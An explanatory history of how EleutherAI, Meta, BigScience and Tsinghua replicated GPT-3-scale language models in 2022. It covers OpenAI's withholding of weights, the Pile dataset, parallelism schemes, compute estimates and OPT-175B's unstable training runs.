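# How long open groups took to replicate GPT-3-scale language models

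## What GPT-3 was and what OpenAI kept back

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, announced it in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that the model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of comparable design, and that it could often take on a new task after seeing a few examples in its input. OpenAI published the paper but not the model. From June 2020, outsiders could apply to send text to GPT-3 on OpenAI's computers and read its replies.

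Groups that wanted a copy of GPT-3 had to train their own, and these models came out in 2022. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, released GPT-NeoX-20B in February. Meta released OPT-175B in May, the international BigScience project released BLOOM in July, and Tsinghua University in Beijing released GLM-130B in August. Replication therefore took between 20 and 26 months, depending on which model one accepts as equivalent to GPT-3.

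### Language models, weights and prompts

A model like GPT-3 is trained only to predict the next token in a stretch of text. Tokens are usually words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually follows would have received a slightly higher probability. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers the model uses to turn its input into a prediction. They start out random, and by the end of training they hold everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, study its internals or train it further without asking its developer.

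Predicting the next word can teach a model to translate or answer questions, though the task seems narrow. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2, explains that text from the web is varied enough to contain natural demonstrations of many tasks. For example, a page with a French sentence followed by its English version demonstrates translation.

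Before GPT-3, developers who wanted good results on a particular task usually fine-tuned a model, training it further on thousands of labelled examples, which changed its weights. Brown and colleagues tested few-shot prompting, which needs no further training. The user writes a handful of worked examples into the input, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unfinished one for the model to complete. For example, the input might contain several English sentences with their French translations, then an English sentence for the model to translate. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples and 71.2% with several, which beat even fine-tuned models that had to answer from memory. It did less well on Natural Questions, a similar test, where it got 29.9% with examples, against 36.6% for a fine-tuned model.

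Larger models benefited more from examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, adding examples lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's smallest model by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%. A small open model trained in the same way would therefore not have shown outsiders the behaviour that made GPT-3 interesting.

### The size of the training run

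GPT-3 is a transformer, the standard neural-network design for language. Each of its 96 layers combines information at each position in the text with information from earlier positions. It processes at most 2,048 tokens at a time. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens and also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters.

Researchers compare such runs by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which they count in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers). A good approximation needs only the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. To make a prediction, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which is two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, so four more. The total is six operations per parameter per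 token:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues gave 3.14 × 10²³ operations because they started from the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. The rule slightly underestimates the total because it leaves out the operations that exchange information between positions in the text, which are usually less than a tenth of the total. A computer that sustained a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to train GPT-3.

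Such a run was expensive even for OpenAI. Its researchers had tried to remove passages from the training text that overlapped with their planned tests, but later found that a bug had let some through. Training the model again would have cost too much, so they measured the effect on the scores and left several tests out of the paper.

### What the paper disclosed

A team that wanted to copy GPT-3 could learn a good deal from the paper. It contains the number and width of the layers for all eight models, the learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights) and the schedule on which it fell, the batch size of 3.2 million tokens, and the settings of Adam, the algorithm that applied the corrections. It also has the recipe for the training text:

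| Source of text | Share of training text | Times the model saw it | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages from Common Crawl | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| English-language Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and WebText2 is a collection of pages that OpenAI gathered by following links. OpenAI weighted the mixture towards sources it thought were better, so the model was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over but on less than half of the filtered web pages. To filter the pages, the team started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text and trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from WebText, Wikipedia and books. They kept mostly the pages that scored as similar to those sources and removed near-duplicates,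 which left about 570 gigabytes.

OpenAI did not release that filtered text. Anyone could download Common Crawl, but a team that followed the paper's description of the filtering would have to build its own classifier and would end up with different pages. The paper gives no such description for the two book collections, which it identifies only as "internet-based books corpora".

OpenAI also kept its training software private. A model this size does not fit in the memory of one chip, so engineers must split it across many and keep them all busy. Brown and colleagues wrote two sentences about this, saying that they had divided the model both within and between its layers and had used Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. They did not state how many chips they used or for how long. Their list of contributions gives a better idea of the work that outsiders did not get in usable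 form. It credits named people with the early codebase, the method of dividing the model, the memory savings that let training run in half precision (16-bit numbers), fast low-level code for the chips, and the tuning of OpenAI's clusters.

OpenAI opened a public GitHub repository, *GPT-3* (2020), on 28 May 2020 and had made it read-only by 3 June. The repository held samples of the model's writing, test data, statistics on the training text and a list of its overlaps with the tests, but no weights or training code.

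### Why OpenAI offered an API

On 11 June 2020, two weeks after the paper, OpenAI (2020) announced an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends text to OpenAI's servers and gets text back. It began as a private beta with companies such as Reddit and Quizlet and a few research institutions, and everyone else had to request access. Customers could adapt the model to some extent by training it on their own examples, but they could not inspect it or run it on their own machines. OpenAI also kept upgrading the models behind the interface, so customers could not rely on having a fixed version.

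In a Q&A last updated in September 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models. The first was that sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The second was that models of this size take so much expertise and money to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could benefit from having them. The third was the risk of misuse, because OpenAI could not foresee what people would do with the model, and it could withdraw access through an API but not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

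The argument about running costs had some force in 2020. Ben Cottier, in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, calculated that GPT-3's weights fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Even in 2022, the best chip for the purpose had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need five of them just to load the model. Running costs would have limited the number of users, but they hardly justified withholding the model. Well-equipped universities could have been among those users. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Meta's model of the same size ran on 16 V100s, the type of chip on which OpenAI had trained GPT-3. In a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, OpenAI (2024)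 quoted its earlier reasons about funding and misuse but left out the cost of running the models.

OpenAI also acted on its concern about misuse. It reviewed each application before launch, looked hardest at products that would let users generate large amounts of free-form text, and promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns. In the 2024 submission, OpenAI reported that it and Microsoft had found and stopped state-backed hackers who were using two later models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the weights on their own hardware. Academics' access was limited too. By September 2020 tens of thousands had applied to OpenAI's research access programme, and OpenAI was starting with what it called a "very limited number". OpenAI's statements don't show how much revenue mattered and how much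 fear of misuse did, since both were reasons to withhold the weights.

### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had already seen others replicate a model it withheld. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and held back the full version for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released the model in stages: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Between August and November, six to nine months after the announcement, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had not worked on language models before, put an equivalent of the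 full model online. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that they had adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from other researchers, and rebuilt the training text from links on the discussion site Reddit. Google provided the computing, which they estimated at about $50,000, and their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most test sets. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because motivated people could replicate the results. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters, and a student project with $50,000 of computing could not have replicated it.

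### What would count as an open equivalent

The students who replicated GPT-2 aimed for the same size and got similar results, so there was little dispute over whether their model counted as a replication. The 2022 models differ from GPT-3 in more ways, and people use at least four standards to judge whether a model replicates it.

Parameter count is the easiest measure to check. OPT-175B matches GPT-3 exactly, BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, GLM-130B has about three-quarters of GPT-3's number and GPT-NeoX-20B has about a ninth. But parameter count doesn't measure how much text a model was trained on. GLM-130B had trained on over 400 billion tokens by the time of its release, according to *GLM-130B* (2022), the announcement by Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG). The rule of six (six FLOP per parameter per token) puts its training compute at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP at least,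 about the same as GPT-3's despite the smaller model.

Training compute depends on both a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and Cottier used it to define a "GPT-3-like model". Such a model predicts text, uses all its parameters on every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, with enough data for its size. That threshold is about a third of GPT-3's own training compute. Only the largest of the eight models in OpenAI's paper passes it, and Cottier classed GPT-NeoX-20B as an attempt that fell short. Cottier also called compute a flawed proxy, since a developer can waste any amount of it.

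Most users care about measured performance. *GLM-130B* adopted this standard for its goal of an open model "as good as GPT-3". The difficulty is deciding how close a model's performance must be to GPT-3's. Cottier allowed a difference of 2% and admitted that the figure was somewhat arbitrary. Outsiders also had to test GPT-3 through the API, on whatever version OpenAI was running at the time.

The last standard is access. EleutherAI put its weights online under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use. Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B only to researchers whose applications it approved, and only for noncommercial work. By 26 July 2022 it had received more than 4,500 requests and admitted 668 institutions and other applicants, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022). Those admitted got far more access than an API offered, but most of the people who had applied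 still didn't have the model.

The release dates below come from the developers' announcements, including EleutherAI's *Announcing 20B* (2022) and Hugging Face's post on BLOOM, *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022). Months are counted from 28 May 2020, when OpenAI made GPT-3 public, not from when training finished, which was earlier.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Release | Full months after GPT-3 |
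|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | 9 February 2022 | 20 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | 3 May 2022 | 23 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | 12 July 2022 | 25 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 130 billion | 4 August 2022 | 26 |

A large model of this type became freely downloadable after 20 months. A model of GPT-3's full size was available after 23 months with Meta's approval, and after 25 months without it.

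## EleutherAI: from the Pile to GPT-NeoX-20B

In July 2020, volunteers on the chat service Discord formed EleutherAI to train their own GPT-3. One of them had brought up a paper that seemed to make such training feasible. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that nobody expected to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do. The group first called itself LibreAI, then took its current name from *eleutheria*, ancient Greek for liberty. It released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, nineteen months after it began.

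The volunteers started with TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, had worked on GPT-2 and still had free access to a large number of them through a Google research programme. The group had to write its own training software and collect its own training text, because OpenAI had released neither.

### The Pile

EleutherAI looked at some raw pages from Common Crawl, was appalled by their quality, and decided to build a dataset of its own. Many volunteers worked on it for months. They called it the Pile and published the paper about it on 1 January 2021. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, put its size at over 825 GiB of raw text (about 886 gigabytes), from 22 sources:

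| Kind of text | Sources |
|---|---|
| Academic and professional | Medical abstracts, medical papers, scientific preprints, court opinions, US patents, philosophy papers, health research grants |
| Web | Common Crawl, pages linked from Reddit, Stack Exchange, English-language Wikipedia |
| Books | BookCorpus2, Bibliotik, Project Gutenberg |
| Dialogue | YouTube subtitles, film subtitles, Ubuntu chat logs, Hacker News, European Parliament proceedings |
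| Other | Program code from GitHub, mathematics problems from DeepMind, emails from the company Enron |

GPT-3's training text came from web pages, books and Wikipedia, while the Pile has much more science, law and program code. EleutherAI copied OpenAI's practice of repeating the better sources, but even a model of GPT-3's exact size would have learned from different text. Black and colleagues called this difference "almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor" in comparing their model with GPT-3. They suspected that the equations in the Pile explained why GPT-NeoX-20B was consistently better at arithmetic than Meta's FairSeq models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. They could not check, because Meta had not released its training text.

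The Pile also helped developers who kept their own models closed. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, confirmed to EleutherAI that it had trained its Jurassic-1 model on the Pile.

### GPT-Neo and GPT-J

The volunteers had to use Mesh TensorFlow to train large models on TPUs, and they had a great deal of trouble with this obscure software library. Their first models, GPT-Neo, had 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. EleutherAI regarded them as practice for something far larger and left the finished weights on its hard drives for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. It had not expected much interest in such small models, but by July people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times.

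GPT-J-6B, with six billion parameters, followed in June 2021. Ben Wang and other volunteers had written simpler training code for it and had much less trouble with the TPUs. According to EleutherAI, it performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter model in OpenAI's paper. An open group had therefore matched that model after 12 months. The volunteers evidently understood the method by then, but they still lacked the means to train a model nearly 30 times larger.

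### CoreWeave's offer and the wait for chips

Google's free TPUs were not enough to train a full GPT-3, as Cottier noted in the Rethink Priorities study. On 2 January 2021, the day after the Pile came out, EleutherAI announced that another donor, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, would supply graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. EleutherAI would use them to train what Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, called a "GPT-3-scale language model".

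CoreWeave provided the GPUs without payment. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, publish the weights and distil the model, which means training a smaller model that imitates it and costs less to run. Cottier found that CoreWeave was starting a cloud business and wanted someone to test its hardware and work out what customers who train large models need.

The volunteers then wrote a new program for GPUs, GPT-NeoX. They built it on Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, open-source packages that already did much of the work of dividing a model among many chips. On 21 March 2021 Sid Black, the lead developer, told members that the code was mostly stable and that they were "pretty much just waiting on the hardware". By July the code could handle 175 billion parameters and people kept asking Leahy for a release date, but a worldwide shortage of GPUs had held up CoreWeave's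 order.

CoreWeave finished the cluster in the second half of 2021. According to EleutherAI's later history, the first results were poor because the volunteers had never used InfiniBand, the fast network that joined the servers, and needed two weeks of trial and error to set it up properly. They created the public log of the training run, *GPT-NeoX 20B Pretraining*, on 4 November, more than seven months after Black's message about waiting for hardware. That wait took up over a third of the 20 months between GPT-3's publication and the release of GPT-NeoX-20B. The group used some of the time to improve its code and train GPT-J, but it could not start on the model it had set out to build.

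### Dividing the model among 96 GPUs

CoreWeave's cluster had 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs, eight in each of 12 servers. Each GPU had 40 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 20-billion-parameter model fill all of that memory, and training needs several times more, mainly because the Adam algorithm stores running averages for every parameter. EleutherAI therefore had to split the model across several GPUs, which it did by combining two methods.

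Tensor parallelism divides the calculations inside each layer. Most of a layer's work is multiplying its inputs by large tables of weights called matrices. EleutherAI split each matrix between two GPUs. Each GPU did half of the multiplication, and the two combined their results before the calculation continued. This happens in every layer, so the two GPUs exchange data constantly and need a very fast connection.

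Pipeline parallelism places different layers of a model on different GPUs. EleutherAI divided GPT-NeoX-20B's 44 layers into four consecutive stages, each passing its output to the next. If a whole batch of text went through in one piece, three of the four stages would be idle at any moment. EleutherAI therefore split each batch into 32 pieces and fed them in one after another. This leaves each stage idle for about 3 of every 35 time slots, while the pipeline fills and empties.

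Two-way tensor parallelism and four-way pipeline parallelism together use 2 × 4 = 8 GPUs, the number in one server. Each server therefore held a complete copy of the model, and the heaviest communication between GPUs stayed within it. The 12 copies trained on different passages of text, and after each step the servers averaged their gradients over the network to keep the copies identical.

Black and colleagues reported that each GPU sustained 117 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in this arrangement, or 37.5% of an A100's theoretical peak of 312 teraFLOP/s.

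### One attempt

Developers usually try several values for the learning rate and other settings, known as hyperparameters, and keep the ones that work best. EleutherAI lacked the means to do that for a 20-billion-parameter model, so it relied on OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had used a learning rate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ for its 13-billion-parameter model and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ for GPT-3 itself. EleutherAI interpolated between the two and chose 0.97 × 10⁻⁴. It took the batch size, about 3.15 million tokens, directly from GPT-3. Black and colleagues admitted that these settings were almost certainly not the best ones, since their model differed from OpenAI's in design and training text.

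One of the differences in design was an accident. Each layer of a transformer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each position separately. In GPT-3, the feed-forward network works on what attention has produced. EleutherAI ran the two side by side and added up the results, because the GPUs then had to exchange data less often. The same change had made its TPU code 15% faster. A step called layer normalization rescales the numbers before they enter each part, and the volunteers meant both parts to share one such step. If x is the input to the layer, the output should have been:

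x + Attention(Norm₁(x)) + FeedForward(Norm₁(x))

The code instead gave each part a normalization with its own weights:

x + Attention(Norm₁(x)) + FeedForward(Norm₂(x))

By the time anyone noticed the mistake, the run had gone too far to restart. Later experiments with small models found no difference in performance, so it probably did no harm. A more serious mistake would have been just as hard to undo, as OpenAI had learned from the bug in its own training text.

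EleutherAI had also done little testing beforehand. All its scaling tests, trial runs and evaluations took the equivalent of 920 hours on the cluster, about half the 1,830 hours of the training run. The group had learned a lot from its smaller models, but Biderman told Cottier that it also "probably got a bit lucky".

Some of the trouble was with storage rather than machine learning. The volunteers wanted to keep copies of the weights from throughout the run so that researchers could study how a model learns, but they had not set aside enough disk space. They decided to move the files to other storage by hand, and the run crashed more than once because they forgot.

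EleutherAI had planned to release GPT-NeoX-20B at the end of 2021. But after one pass through the Pile, the model's predictions on text outside the training set were still improving, so they began a second pass. They stopped training in late January 2022. EleutherAI later gave the total as 400 billion tokens, but the paper's 150,000 steps of 3.15 million tokens each come to 472.5 billion.

EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B on 2 February and released the weights a week later. It described the delay as a thank-you to its donors. In the meantime, people could try the model on GooseAI, a paid service that CoreWeave ran with a partner. On the day of the announcement, CoreWeave (2022) advertised GPT-NeoX-20B as the largest publicly available language model.

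GPT-NeoX-20B was not as good as GPT-3. On LAMBADA, where a model supplies the last word of a passage, it got 72.0% right, against 75.2% for GPT-3. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, it got 53.5%, against 59.2%. It did better than GPT-3 at subtracting two-digit numbers (68% against 58%) but much worse at adding three-digit ones (10% against 34%). All these tests used prompts without examples, although GPT-3 was known for how well it performed with them. EleutherAI, which had trained its model on donated GPUs, could not afford to test GPT-3 with examples through OpenAI's API.

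### How far short of GPT-3's compute

The rule of six gives the model's training compute:

6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (472.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²² FLOP

This is 18% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cottier's figure for GPT-NeoX-20B is much higher, at 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, just under the threshold of 10²³ for a "GPT-3-like model". It seems to be an estimate based on the hardware, since 96 A100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed would perform that many operations. The paper's own measurements give a lower total of 7.4 × 10²² FLOP, based on a run of 1,830 hours (76 days) at 117 teraFLOP/s per GPU.

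A memory-saving technique probably accounts for most of the remaining gap. Calculating how each weight should change requires the intermediate results of the model's prediction. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so EleutherAI's program discarded most of them and recalculated them when needed. Each prediction takes two operations per parameter per token, so repeating it raises the total from six to eight. 8 × N × D is 7.6 × 10²², close to the number of operations the GPUs seem to have performed.

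Because the repeated operations taught the model nothing new, 5.7 × 10²² is the fairer figure to compare with GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³, which comes from the same rule. By that measure, GPT-NeoX-20B fell well short of Cottier's threshold.

The speed of the cluster also shows what a full replication would have required:

96 × (117 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.12 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

(3.15 × 10²³) ÷ (1.12 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 325 days

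This estimate assumes that the cluster ran without interruption. It is also optimistic if the 117 teraFLOP/s included repeated operations, because the useful speed would then have been lower. By the rule of six, GPT-3 needed 5.6 times as much compute as GPT-NeoX-20B, which took 76 days to train, so the same cluster would have needed about 424 days at that pace. A run that began on 4 November 2021 would have ended in late September 2022 at the earliest, and more likely in January 2023. Meta, BigScience and Tsinghua had all released their models by then.

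Volunteers could not have afforded to rent the hardware. Google charged about $2.93 an hour for an A100 in 2022, according to Cottier. At that price, EleutherAI's final run would have cost about $515,000, and a run of GPT-3's size at the same efficiency would have cost about $2.9 million.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

Black told Cottier that EleutherAI probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs. Cottier was sceptical, and after reading a draft that said so, Black put the probability at 40–50%. The project's history mostly supports Black's view that compute was the obstacle. CoreWeave had promised enough GPUs for a model on GPT-3's scale, and the code for one was ready months before the cluster was. The code's GitHub page also still included EleutherAI's hope to "progress up to 175B parameters" after the finished 20-billion-parameter model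 was listed there. This suggests the group had not meant to stop at 20 billion, although volunteers may not have updated the sentence.

Charles Foster, who had taken part in EleutherAI, gave a different account in a comment on Cottier's summary on the forum LessWrong. Foster cited worry about speeding up the competition to build more powerful models, the lack of someone to lead the project, and the difficulty most people would have had using a 175-billion-parameter model.

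According to Black and colleagues, the cheapest way to run GPT-NeoX-20B was on two high-end gaming cards or a single workstation GPU. A model of GPT-3's size needed at least five of the best data-centre chips. EleutherAI had worried about hardware requirements from the start, since its deal with CoreWeave already included a smaller, distilled version.

The lack of a leader seems to refer to the period after the 20-billion-parameter run, since Black and Biderman led the run itself. Leahy left to found Conjecture, an AI safety company that opened in March 2022. Wang and Leo Gao, the Pile paper's first author, went to OpenAI. Leahy had concluded that people won't do boring work for long unless someone pays them, and training a much larger model involves a lot of it. In a statement that The Decoder quoted, EleutherAI said its contributors' full-time jobs were the biggest obstacle to what it could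 achieve.

There is less evidence that worry about racing held the group back. Black and colleagues took the risk seriously and warned that their case for release depended on the circumstances. But they argued that GPT-NeoX-20B would do little to speed up the leading laboratories, which already had better models. The same argument would have applied to a copy of GPT-3. Some members may still have felt uneasy about going further, and in a volunteer group that could have been enough to stop them from offering to help.

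Black's and Foster's explanations are compatible if they apply to different periods. Until November 2021, EleutherAI did not have enough GPUs to train a 175-billion-parameter model. After February 2022, more GPUs might not have been enough, because the people who knew how to use them were leaving. In May 2022, Meta began giving researchers a model of GPT-3's size, so the group had less reason to build another.

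At the end of 2022, five freely available language models were larger than GPT-NeoX-20B and two others were the same size, and EleutherAI felt it no longer had to train large models to study them. By its own account, it became a non-profit research institute in early 2023 and shifted its focus to how models learn, how they work inside and how to test them.

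## Meta: OPT-175B

Meta used about ten times as many GPUs to replicate GPT-3 as EleutherAI had, and it paid engineers to run them. Its model, OPT-175B (Open Pre-trained Transformer), was the first declared replication of GPT-3 to reach its full size. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, called replication their "primary goal", and for that reason they did not apply the available methods for making a model's output less toxic. They wanted researchers elsewhere to be able to study the weights of such a model, which OpenAI's API did not allow. They also trained eight smaller models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, including two, at 30 and 66 billion, that filled the gap between 13 billion and 175 billion in OpenAI's series.

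Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 GPUs for three months, according to notes in *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) on a talk by Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT paper. The engineers calculated that training would take 33 days without interruptions, which left about two months to design and tune the model. They ended up spending about one month on preparation and two on training. Zhang told an audience at Stanford in March 2023 that more engineers would not have helped much, because the team could do only one run at a time and each took weeks.

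### OpenAI's settings and Meta's text

Zhang and colleagues took most of their settings from OpenAI's paper, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable run. They used a smaller batch and planned to use twice OpenAI's learning rate, but later had to lower it.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 96 | 96 |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Batch size | 3.2 million tokens | 2 million tokens |
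| Highest planned learning rate | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Text available | about 500 billion tokens | about 180 billion tokens |
| Length of training | 300 billion tokens | about 300 billion tokens |
| Type of GPU | Nvidia V100 | Nvidia A100 |

Meta built its training text from three existing collections. The first was part of the training text of RoBERTa, an earlier Meta language model. It contained books, stories and news articles, and the team updated the news articles through 28 September 2021.

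The second was EleutherAI's Pile. Meta used only eight of its 22 sources, including Common Crawl, Wikipedia, US patents and film subtitles. The engineers tested the sources on a model of 1.3 billion parameters and dropped those that made training less stable, along with others they considered unsuitable. The omitted material included program code and scientific papers, so Meta trained OPT-175B on a rather different mixture than EleutherAI used for GPT-NeoX-20B.

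The third collection came from Reddit, where conversations branch because several people can reply to the same comment. Language models are trained on text in a single sequence, so Meta kept only the longest chain of replies in each thread, which shrank the collection by about two-thirds.

Zhang and colleagues then removed near-duplicates and found the Pile "particularly full" of them. This left about 180 billion tokens for a training run of about 300 billion, so the model saw the average passage 1.7 times. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 for the same number of tokens, but drew them from almost three times as much text. When someone at Stanford asked what to change if the team could start again, Zhang said to get far more data.

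Small trial runs revealed at least one serious fault in the training text. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes based partly on the team's logbook, describes how the engineers tested their code and data on a smaller model before the full run. An early version of the text contained surplus escape characters, which mark special symbols in computer files. These characters are easy to predict, so the model's error fell even though it had not become better at language.

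### Sharing the model among 992 GPUs

Meta rented its A100s from a cloud provider, apparently Microsoft, judging by the terms in the logbook. Each GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as EleutherAI's, but training a model this size takes far more. The weights and their gradients (the calculated corrections, one for each weight) took up two bytes each per parameter. Adam's two running averages took up another four bytes each:

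(2 + 2 + 4 + 4) × (175 × 10⁹) = 2.1 × 10¹² bytes, or 2,100 gigabytes

Meta split the weights, gradients and averages across its GPUs with its own open-source tool, Fully Sharded Data Parallel. Each GPU stores about 2 gigabytes of this data if all 992 hold equal shares. To compute a layer, the GPUs collect the weights they are missing from one another, then discard them after the calculation. The team combined this method with tensor parallelism but did not use pipeline stages, which EleutherAI had relied on.

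The GPUs reached up to 147 teraFLOP/s each, 47% of their theoretical peak. Meta AI put this at roughly 17% above what Nvidia's own researchers had published for similar hardware. EleutherAI had reached 117 teraFLOP/s on a cluster a tenth of the size, and keeping chips busy generally gets harder as their number grows. Meta's engineers had much more trouble keeping the training run going than making it fast.

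### False starts in October

Meta set up the team in about September 2021, and the team began trying to train the full-size model in October. The engineers started with settings from other language-model groups at Meta rather than OpenAI's, and the first run disappointed them. For the second, they increased weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large, but the model's error soon stopped falling.

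Meta's engineers moved closer to OpenAI's settings for the third run, then found a bug in their tensor-parallelism code. Some of the earlier runs had been wasted because nobody could tell the effects of a bad setting from those of the bug. The engineers went back to an older version of the code for the fourth run and had a repaired version by the sixth. In the tenth, they doubled the batch size from 2 million tokens to 4 million, saw no real difference and returned to 2 million, which gave the model more weight updates for the same amount of text.

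Zhang conceded in the abstract of the Stanford talk that the experiments would look "rather haphazard" (Fu 2023, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, sent to the seminar's mailing list). The team did not have enough computing time to test each choice separately. EleutherAI had the same problem with a much smaller model.

### Run 11

On 5 November the engineers began their eleventh run, which they hoped would produce the final model. They chose a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, five times OpenAI's, and added normalization steps from recent research. The run became unstable within a few hundred steps.

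The engineers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its previous value and tightened gradient clipping, which limits how much any one batch can change the model. Clipping treats all the gradients as one vector and, if it is longer than a set threshold, shortens it to that length without changing its direction. They lowered the threshold from 2.5 to 1.5 and then to 1.0, but the gradients kept spiking. They also tried skipping batches with unusually large gradients, which didn't help much either.

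Some of their other changes dealt with the number format. The model used 16-bit numbers called FP16, which cannot go above 65,504. Each layer contained a function called GELU, and the usual way to calculate it involves the cube of the input. The cube of 41 is already 68,921, too large for FP16. The team replaced GELU with ReLU, which only turns negative numbers into zero and cannot overflow in this way. They also rearranged a calculation that multiplies two lists of numbers, A and B, and then scales the result by a factor n:

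n × (A · B) = (√n × A) · (√n × B)

The two sides are mathematically equal. But when n is a small fraction, the right-hand side shrinks the numbers before multiplying them, so the intermediate result is less likely to exceed the limit.

After these changes the run kept going, but the engineers could not tell whether the model was learning anything. In mid-November they gave up on run 11 and started again.

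For run 12, Meta's engineers followed OpenAI's paper and Nvidia's published Megatron code as closely as they could. The two sources agreed, and there was some evidence that their settings worked for large models. The engineers removed the extra normalization but kept ReLU. After dozens of restarts, run 12 became OPT-175B. Its settings were mostly the ones OpenAI had published 18 months earlier, so the team might have saved several weeks by using them from the start, though they would still have had to find the bug in their own code.

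### Machines that kept failing

The first 15 or so segments of run 12 ended mainly because of faulty hardware or system software. GPUs dropped out, the software that carried data between them failed, and sometimes the whole job froze for no apparent reason. The engineers then paused the run, tested the machines, removed any that looked faulty and continued from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The logbook quoted in *Infrastructure and platforms for training* has many short entries such as "Node failure at ~1950 steps". The team noted that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour.

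Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts involving hardware failures and replaced more than 100 machines in about two months. They estimated from the difference between these two numbers that the system had also restarted itself over 70 times. That figure is less certain, because it would be too high if they often replaced several machines at once.

Failures were frequent because all the machines had to work at the same time, not because each one was especially unreliable. GPUs of this type usually come eight to a machine, so 992 of them would fill 124 machines. If the team replaced 100 machines in 63 days, the average machine lasted about 78 days, but the team lost one every 15 hours on average. At the same failure rate, EleutherAI's 12 servers would have lost one every six or seven days. A volunteer group could handle that in its spare time, while Meta needed people on call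 and some replacement GPUs.

### When the loss diverged

The loss also diverged during the run. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and it normally falls slowly during training. When it diverges, it rises sharply and doesn't recover, so continuing the run wastes computing time.

FP16 probably made this worse. The format overflows on large numbers and rounds very small ones, including many gradients, to zero. Programs therefore multiply the loss by a large factor before calculating the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same factor. They lower the factor whenever a gradient overflows and raise it while none do. When training diverged, overflows were so frequent that the factor fell towards zero, and small gradients were again rounded to zero.

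Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to collapse and the outputs of the model's last layer rose sharply. They therefore restarted from earlier checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's outputs would shrink rather than keep growing.

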